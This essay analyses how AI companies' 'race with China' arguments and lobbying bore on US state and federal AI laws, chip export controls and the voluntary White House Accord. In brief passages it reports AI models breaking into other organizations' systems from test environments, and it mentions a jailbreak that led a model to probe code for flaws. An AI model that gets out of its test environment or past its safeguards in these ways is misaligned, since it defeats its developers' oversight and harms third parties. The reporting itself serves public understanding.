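Research on other industries has produced very different estimates of the returns to lobbying. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examined a 2004 tax break for companies that brought foreign profits back to the United States. It estimated that companies that lobbied for the tax break gained more than $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. But companies with large foreign profits had the most to gain, so they also had the strongest reason to lobby. Any one of them could have claimed the tax break without lobbying, as long as the others got it passed. The estimate compares the companies' tax savings with their lobbying spending, so it can't show how much the lobbying contributed to those savings.

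Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) modeled how companies' spending affected the chance that energy bills would become law. Spending changed that chance very little, but the bills were worth so much that the average return was above 130%. Similarly, if a proposed AI rule would cost a developer $1 billion, $2 million of lobbying pays for itself by cutting the chance of the rule by 0.2 percentage points. No study of a few dozen AI bills could detect an effect that small. A company may therefore have good reason to lobby even though researchers find no sign that lobbying works.

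Reverse causation makes the effect of lobbying even harder to measure. A company in trouble with the government has an obvious reason to hire lobbyists, and Anthropic's lobbying grew during its fight with the Pentagon. A simple comparison might therefore suggest that lobbying causes bad relations with the government. It is also easy to give lobbying too much credit for favorable decisions. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* says big spenders have "been rewarded" with support for data centers and permission to sell advanced chips to China. Nvidia's lobbying budget did grow sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, but the order of events doesn't show that the money caused the decision on chip sales.

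*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) tracked 98 policy issues and found that the side with more resources often failed to get its way. Both sides usually had wealthy allies, and whoever defended the existing policy had an advantage. The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so a company that opposes one has this advantage and may win without a persuasive argument. Federal preemption of state AI laws is a better test of AI companies' influence, because Congress would have to pass a new law.

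Some of the most convincing studies look at access instead of spending. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. Anthropic's first-quarter report lists three new lobbyists, including President Biden's former liaison to the Senate and a former House aide who had left Congress that January. They may bring both knowledge and connections, and their pay appears in the same total.

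In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman reported an experiment in which a political group asked members of Congress for meetings. Senior officials took part three to four times as often when the request revealed that the attendees were donors. The researchers chose at random which offices learned this, so the offices' existing views can't explain the difference. Donations can therefore determine who gets to make an argument, which is one way the effect of rhetoric could depend on money.

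### Do the companies that talk most about China spend most?

The available figures show no simple relationship between a company's use of the race argument and its lobbying spending. OpenAI has made all four uses of the argument, but it spent the least of the six companies on lobbying in each of the three quarters in the table. Meta spent the most, and Zuckerberg has used the argument since 2018, but Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and digital taxes, and would need a large lobbying operation even if China had no AI industry. Nvidia's quarterly spending fell by about a third between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the dispute over chip exports continued.

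Donations to campaign groups could change the ranking because they are much larger than lobbying spending. Some come from individuals, however, and a donation from Brockman is not equivalent to one from OpenAI. Anthropic further complicates the comparison because it uses strong language about China but also donates large sums in support of regulation.

With only six companies, even a fairly strong pattern could be a coincidence. If a researcher ranked them by spending and by their use of race rhetoric, the two rankings would have to be almost identical (a rank correlation of about 0.89) to pass the usual statistical test. Company size could also produce such a match, since larger companies publish more and employ more lobbyists.

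Some of the companies also share lobbying firms. Issue One found that the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, 31 of whom worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the companies. If one of those 31 persuades a senator with an argument about China, it may be impossible to tell which client's rhetoric worked.

### A way to separate words from money

A better study would compare requests instead of companies. Each observation would be one company's position on one issue in one quarter, such as OpenAI on copyright in early 2025. The researcher would then:

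1. collect the company's dated submissions, testimony, essays and advertisements, and have readers who don't know the outcome mark which requests it supported by referring to China;
2. count the lobbyists listed under each issue, since companies don't divide their spending by issue, and add the dates and sizes of donations;
3. record what officials did afterwards, including the requests they refused, and whether they adopted the company's reasons.

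Anthropic's second-quarter report shows that the second step is possible. It lists seven lobbyists under defense, five under labor, three each under energy and health, and two under consumer safety. These counts are a rough measure, because a lobbyist may spend a week on one subject and an hour on another.

Comparing requests from the same company in the same quarter would control for anything that helps all the requests equally, such as a donation to Trump's inauguration or a friend in the White House. If the requests that mentioned China succeeded more often than the others, despite similar lobbying effort, the China argument would be a more plausible cause. But companies probably mention China where they expect it to work, and an official who already wants faster data center construction might approve a request for it with or without the argument.

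An experiment could deal with this problem by extending Kalla and Broockman's method. A group would send congressional offices the same policy request, choosing at random whether to include an argument about China and whether to reveal that its members were donors. These invented results show how often offices might agree to support the request:

| Request | Donations not mentioned | Donations mentioned |
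|---|---|---|
| Without the China argument | 10% | 20% |
| With the China argument | 14% | 30% |

Here the argument adds 4 percentage points by itself and 10 when the office knows about the donations. If we could compare only donors who talked about China with non-donors who didn't, we would see a 20-point difference but couldn't tell how much came from the argument and how much from the money. Real lobbying records usually allow only this kind of comparison, because the companies that make the argument also pay lobbyists and often donate.

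## Decisions on AI safety laws

Case histories can help determine whether an argument about China changed a particular decision, which lobbying totals can't show. They can show whether officials heard the argument before deciding (a hoop test, in Collier's terms), whether they gave it as a reason (a straw-in-the-wind test), and what else would have led them to the same decision.

### The veto of SB 1047

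State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. In August 2024, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, partly at Anthropic's request. Both houses then passed the bill.

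Opponents of SB 1047 used the race argument openly. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer. Legislators passed the bill anyway.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models. He also worried about holding back innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed with State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

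OpenAI's letter against the bill warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California, which probably mattered more to Newsom as governor than the prospect of China winning. Several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Newsom may have heard the China argument in private and left it out of his veto message, but little in the public record suggests it was decisive.

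### Trump's repeal and the Action Plan

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House, as quoted by Abiri, called the requirements "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership."

The best-known race argument for repealing Biden's AI order came a week after the repeal, too late to have caused it. On January 27, David Sacks wrote that a new model from DeepSeek, released on the day of the repeal, proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." The Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other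 orders on the day he repealed this one. A new president undoing his predecessor's work is enough to explain the timing. Companies could still have contributed earlier, since Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump the month the party adopted its platform.

The race argument is much more prominent in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan's premise is that winning the AI race is both a national security and an economic imperative. The administration wrote that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", as quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. It told agencies to look for regulations to remove and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. It also called for government testing of frontier models for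 national security risks.

Companies had made the race argument to the White House in March, so the plan passes the hoop test, meaning that they could have influenced it. But Trump had set the goal of AI dominance before that, so the companies are more likely to have influenced which rules the plan targeted than why it targeted them. OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal preemption of state laws. The plan instead used financial pressure on the states, a weaker measure, because only Congress could preempt their laws.

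### Congress refuses to block state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had long held this view. He opened a 2016 hearing by warning that "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia could have "grave implications for national security," according to Roll Call. The hearing was a year before China published its national AI plan, and before Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officials. Company rhetoric may have strengthened Cruz's view but probably didn't create it.

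On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Abiri records that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said at a hearing in May that "we want to win against China", but she still worked with the Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove the moratorium. Blackburn argued that states had to be able to protect children and artists until Congress passed its own protections. Her state, Tennessee, had a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to the moratorium.

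The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium overstates how much opposition the moratorium faced. Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version, but she withdrew her support, and Cruz, unable to win, then voted for removal himself.

In the autumn, supporters tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and agencies to withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. He justified the order by writing that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

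This is the clearest case of an official giving the race as the main reason for leniency. But the companies had asked for the same thing for other reasons too, above all the cost of complying with fifty different sets of rules. A president can't repeal a state law, and in 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so in a legislative framework. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the framework as not yet enacted.

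Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that people use it "to unlock" policies such as preemption and that those policies should be judged on their own merits. Some Republicans also have doubts. Representative Blake Moore of Utah complained in January 2026 that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies went with it.

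### Three states pass laws anyway

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the earlier bill's requirements for outside audits and shutdown. An expert panel that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended an approach based on transparency. Anthropic supported the bill.

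The race argument was widespread by then. In 2025, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China. According to Transformer, its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead."

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's order. The legislature had passed a stricter version, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

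Illinois went further than California in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The threat of federal lawsuits evidently didn't persuade Illinois to choose a weaker law than California's.

The race argument did not stop a law in any of the three states. It could still have helped to weaken one, as Dür's point about prevented rules suggests, because SB 53 and the final RAISE Act both require less of companies than the bills that came before them. But concerns about cost and consistency between states would explain these changes equally well. State officials are also a difficult audience for the race argument, because voters hold them responsible for local harms and will not blame them if the US loses the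 race to China.

### The slowdown and the White House Accord

Trump refused the slowdown that Amodei had proposed in September 2026. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that on September 29, the day he hosted AI executives at the White House, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had also rejected working with China on AI safety, the last step of Amodei's plan, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

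What the executives signed that day was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls:

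1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
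4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

The Accord is not legally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted only that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The passages in webindia123's account set no deadlines, penalties or limits on how fast anyone may develop AI. They also give the government no right to inspect anything and don't require companies to publish their audits. A company that ignored its promise might still face a claim under existing law that it had misled customers or investors.

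The layer on hacking responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Amodei called the Accord "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

This decision fits with Trump believing in the race, since Basu reports that he increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The leading developers evidently didn't persuade him to make it, because several of their heads had just asked for more restraint. But Trump's general dislike of regulation, which one source also gave as his reason in May, explains the decision even if competition with China played no part.

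Trump has been more willing to give security agencies a role. The order he signed on June 2, after the delay in May, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). This is close to what Mügge expected, that security officials would gain influence over AI even as the government declined to regulate it in other ways.

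### Federal bills and the charge of regulatory capture

Congress had passed none of the major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference |
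|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes AI safety bills more likely to pass, but Trump could veto them. Federal law does not preempt state AI laws, which is a setback for the companies that have asked for preemption since 2025.

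Sacks called Amodei's November proposal for a federal law "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October 2025, he had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state laws. The argument is that a rich company protects its position by frightening officials into passing rules that require audits and lawyers, which a new competitor can't afford.

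As a leading developer, Anthropic has something to gain from limits. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most start-ups. Amodei also proposed letting the government block risky training runs, including Anthropic's. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose that. The charge of regulatory capture can also apply to people who oppose rules, because companies can capture regulation by preventing it as well as by writing it. Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among Sacks's investments.

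### OpenAI's copyright request

Trump adopted the reasoning behind OpenAI's March 2025 request for freedom to train on copyrighted material. When he presented the Action Plan in July, he said developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book a model learned from, and that China wasn't paying.

Despite AI companies' race rhetoric, the Action Plan contained no copyright provision, and the White House's 2026 framework left the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal. Judges had already begun to rule on grounds other than the AI race. In June 2025, one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Another judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He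 called the suggestion that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology "ridiculous" and thought the companies would find a way to pay for the material if they needed it.

The president repeated OpenAI's race argument, and developers won partial victories in court that owed nothing to it. The judges based their decisions on how the companies used the books and how this affected the market for them. This suggests that a researcher who compared only requests with results would be wrong to count the outcome as a modest success for the race argument.

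### Delay in Europe

The European Union has eased its rules with much less talk of war. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Duties for AI built into products that already have safety rules could be postponed to as late as August 2028. The proposal kept the main duties for makers of general-purpose models.

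Supporters of the delay cited competitiveness. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, and dozens of European chief executives had asked for a pause. This is a kind of race argument, but it comes from a region trying to catch up and mostly concerns growth rather than survival. Another cause of the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. American pressure may also have contributed. In Paris in February 2025, Vance had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry.

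If the European Commission postpones rules without claiming that national survival is at stake, ordinary economic worries might also explain much of the leniency in Washington. The security language could still affect how far officials go, since the Commission postponed duties that Trump would probably have tried to abolish.

### Does leniency buy a lead?

A decision can be a mistake whoever caused it. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that deregulation would make a country safer only if three assumptions hold:

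- **Durable lead.** A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close.
- **Low drag.** Rules slow developers enough that removing them makes a real difference. (The name is confusing, because people who hold this view think the drag from regulation is high.)
- **Net benefit.** Being first adds more to a country's security than fast, lightly governed deployment takes away.

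Abiri disputes the first by citing how quickly Chinese models caught up. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and private investment of $109 billion in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He points to openly released models, researchers who change jobs, and falling costs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years.

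These figures are good evidence that followers catch up with earlier leading models, but weaker evidence that they match the current ones. When two models both approach a perfect score on a test, the gap between their scores must shrink, even if the gap between their abilities does not. Graylin's more recent estimate of a two- or three-month lead does support Abiri. That could change if AI takes over AI research.

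On the second assumption, Abiri has many examples but few from AI law:

| Example | Finding he cites | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| British financial "sandbox", where firms test products under supervision | Authorization took 40% less time | A sandbox relaxes some of the usual rules, so its success may support lighter regulation |
| American drug approval | Median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 | Faster review is compared with slower review, not with none |
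| IBM's data standards | Clearing outside data took 58% less time | IBM adopted these standards itself |
| Survey of institutional investors | 57% named clear rules as the main driver of growth | The survey concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrency |

Stronger evidence for his view comes from a review of 58 studies of environmental regulation, which he reads as showing that such rules tend to encourage innovation. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy. He concedes that bad rules slow companies down. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and some small banks stopped offering mortgages.

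On the third assumption, Abiri argues that because AI spreads so fast, a country that races ahead soon gives its adversaries the same dangerous capabilities. He expects the harm to come first from disinformation and cyberattacks, later from biological weapons, and eventually from AI that nobody can control. The testing incidents of 2026 make uncontrollable AI less speculative than it was when he wrote. The opposing view, an old idea in international relations that he attributes to A.F.K. Organski, is that a clearly stronger country is safer because nobody dares to attack it. That view, like the first assumption, depends on whether a lead of a few months could make a country that much stronger.

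The best reply to Abiri starts from his own evidence. If the American lead is only two or three months, a rule that delays American companies by three months could erase it. He reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, so a safety review can take longer than the entire lead. Another objection, from Sacks's complaint about Biden's order, is that a country's rules bind only its own companies. Legislatures also don't always write the well-designed rules that Abiri has in mind.

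Abiri can reply that China also regulates AI. It has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, though it dropped a proposal to license them all in advance, apparently to help its developers. He also says that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardized, which suggests that the six months were partly because the process was new.

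How much a rule slows AI developers depends on what it requires. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents, which should hardly slow their research. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, could delay a product by months, although the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime. The waiting periods and limits on capability growth proposed by Amodei and in the SAFE AI Act would slow development by design. The reply to Abiri is strong for those proposals but much weaker for the laws that states have passed, which are the ones Trump's order targets.

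### The cases compared

| Decision | Race argument | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | The bill would let China take the lead | Vetoed | Newsom wanted to protect California's industry and objected to the design |
| Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Rules hold back only American companies | Repealed | A campaign promise to undo Biden's policies |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | America must win, so companies need freedom from red tape | Pressure on federal and state rules, some testing | Trump had already chosen the goal |
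| Moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | State laws would cost America the race | Removed, 99 to 1 | Senators wanted to protect children, artists and states' powers |
| SB 53, September 2025 | A patchwork of state laws helps China | Signed | It asked less of companies than SB 1047 |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Companies must be free to win | Signed, but state laws remain | Companies wanted one set of rules |
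| RAISE Act, December 2025 | State safety laws help China win | Signed after changes that weakened it | Hochul wanted to match California |
| SB 315, July 2026 | The federal case against all state laws | Signed, with audits | State officials answer for local harms |
| Slowdown, September 2026 | America must stay ahead | Refused, voluntary Accord instead | Trump dislikes regulation |
| OpenAI's copyright request, 2025 | Without fair use, the race is over | No new law, mixed court rulings | Judges applied existing copyright law |
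| EU AI Act duties, from 2025 | Europe is falling behind | High-risk duties postponed | Technical standards were late |

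## Decisions where the race argument brought stricter controls

In these cases, companies mostly used the race argument to oppose domestic rules. Chip export controls show that the argument does not always make officials lenient. Nvidia says selling its chips abroad will help the United States win, while Anthropic says the country will win by keeping chips from China. The federal government has sided with each company at different times.

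### From chipmaking tools to chips

Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose fifteen members included executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2021 the commission asked for much more public money for AI, which suited such companies, but also for new restrictions. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) set the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse by default to let China buy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

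The commission proposed much lighter controls on chips themselves. It wanted sellers of the most powerful chips to certify that buyers would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance, and to report what they sold to China. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably do "substantial damage" to the American chip industry, and it expected controls on algorithms to fail because the algorithms were already widely available.

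President Biden's administration went further in October 2022 by restricting China's access to both advanced chips and the tools used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave mainly military reasons in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China was using such technology to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems and to speed up military decisions. One official also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

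Transformer, citing Wired, traces these controls to a few people who had worked together at the think tank CSET and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had served on the commission. Another, Tarun Chhabra, later joined Anthropic. Company lobbying is a poor explanation for the controls, because Anthropic was then less than two years old with no product on sale, and Nvidia stood to lose customers. The commission's industry members may have helped convince officials that China was a threat, but officials chose a remedy that the commission had warned about, at least in its broader forms, and did so at Nvidia's expense.

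### Anthropic against Nvidia

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for AI Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries could buy only limited quantities, and China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. The rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it.

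Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and asked the new administration to strengthen it. Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, had already objected in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* that it would cover technology found in ordinary gaming computers and weaken America's competitiveness. The statement, issued shortly before Trump returned to office, also praised his first administration for showing how America wins.

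Times of Ahmedabad (2025) reproduces a report in which an Nvidia spokesperson also answered Anthropic directly, pointing out that China had half of the world's AI researchers and saying that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic saw China's strength as a reason to protect the American advantage in computing power, while Nvidia saw it as a reason to think that denying China chips would fail.

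Since then, the government has changed direction repeatedly:

| Date | Decision | Company whose position it was closer to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden issues the diffusion rule | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell its H20 chip to China | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Trump's administration withdraws the diffusion rule | Nvidia |
| July 2025 | Officials promise licenses for the H20 | Nvidia |
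| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, and officials ease the licensing rules | Nvidia |
| November 2026 | New rule restricts Chinese use of American chips in other countries | Anthropic |

Neither company necessarily caused the decisions it liked. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that the rule was a top target for both the administration and several AI and chip companies, which found it too complex. Trump was also about to visit the Gulf, where governments wanted to buy large numbers of chips. Nvidia's argument may have added little to these reasons.

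Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping it just within the export limits as tightened in 2023. When the administration began requiring licenses to export it, Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on the H20 the month before, but so had members of both parties in Congress, who were alarmed by DeepSeek's success.

The reversal in July came days after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended it by saying that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. Nvidia had used similar reasoning, and its version of the race argument reached the president's circle before Lutnick repeated it. That sequence is necessary for the argument to have influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove that it did. Lutnick also linked the sales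 to a trade agreement on Chinese magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed.

### A permission that China did not want

The H200 decision had a similar mixture of causes. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), it followed months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Nvidia had to ship the Taiwan-made chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff before they went on to China. The tariff raised money but did nothing to help American chips win customers from Huawei, so market share can't have been its purpose.

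Although the administration described AI as a race for dominance, officials then approved large-scale chip sales to its rival, China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the export control agency had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

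Few of the chips reached mainland China, because Beijing restricted imports. Reuters reported in November, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia.

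Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." But if Beijing turns away American chips that it could have, allowing companies to sell them won't keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang's defenders can reply that years of controls taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Chhabra drew the opposite lesson in his Senate testimony, quoting Xi's admission in April 2025 that China lacked some "key core technologies." The admission shows that China was short of what the controls denied it, but it also explains why Xi would want to replace American suppliers whatever Washington decided.

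Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Days later, the administration issued a rule restricting remote access, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in a data center abroad, such as one in Malaysia, without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers abroad now need a license to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licenses unless the buyer is American-owned.

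The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China and set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason for ending the shipments.

The Megaspeed affair and pressure from Congress explain the timing of the rule better than Anthropic's call in May for stricter controls. The affair had embarrassed the administration, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes an open disagreement over it between the Treasury and Commerce departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.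 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although export controls are normally Commerce's job. In Congress, the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access.

Officials who want a trade truce with China have a reason to permit chip sales even if they believe the sales help China catch up. Trump's remark also points to this motive, which race rhetoric leaves out. Some of Nvidia's victories may have depended more on relations with Beijing than on anything the company said about winning the race.

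### Government review of models

Chip controls restrict what companies can sell to foreigners. In June 2026, the government also became involved in whether American developers could release their own models.

In May, Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the executive order on government review of AI models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. This made the order more lenient, although the review was voluntary in both versions. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) also describes the May version as broader.

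The published order still gave intelligence officials a new role. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the government tests models' hacking abilities through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's terms, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing.

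Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement by another route. Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public.

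Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the government's evidence as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor, other public models could find them too, and applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

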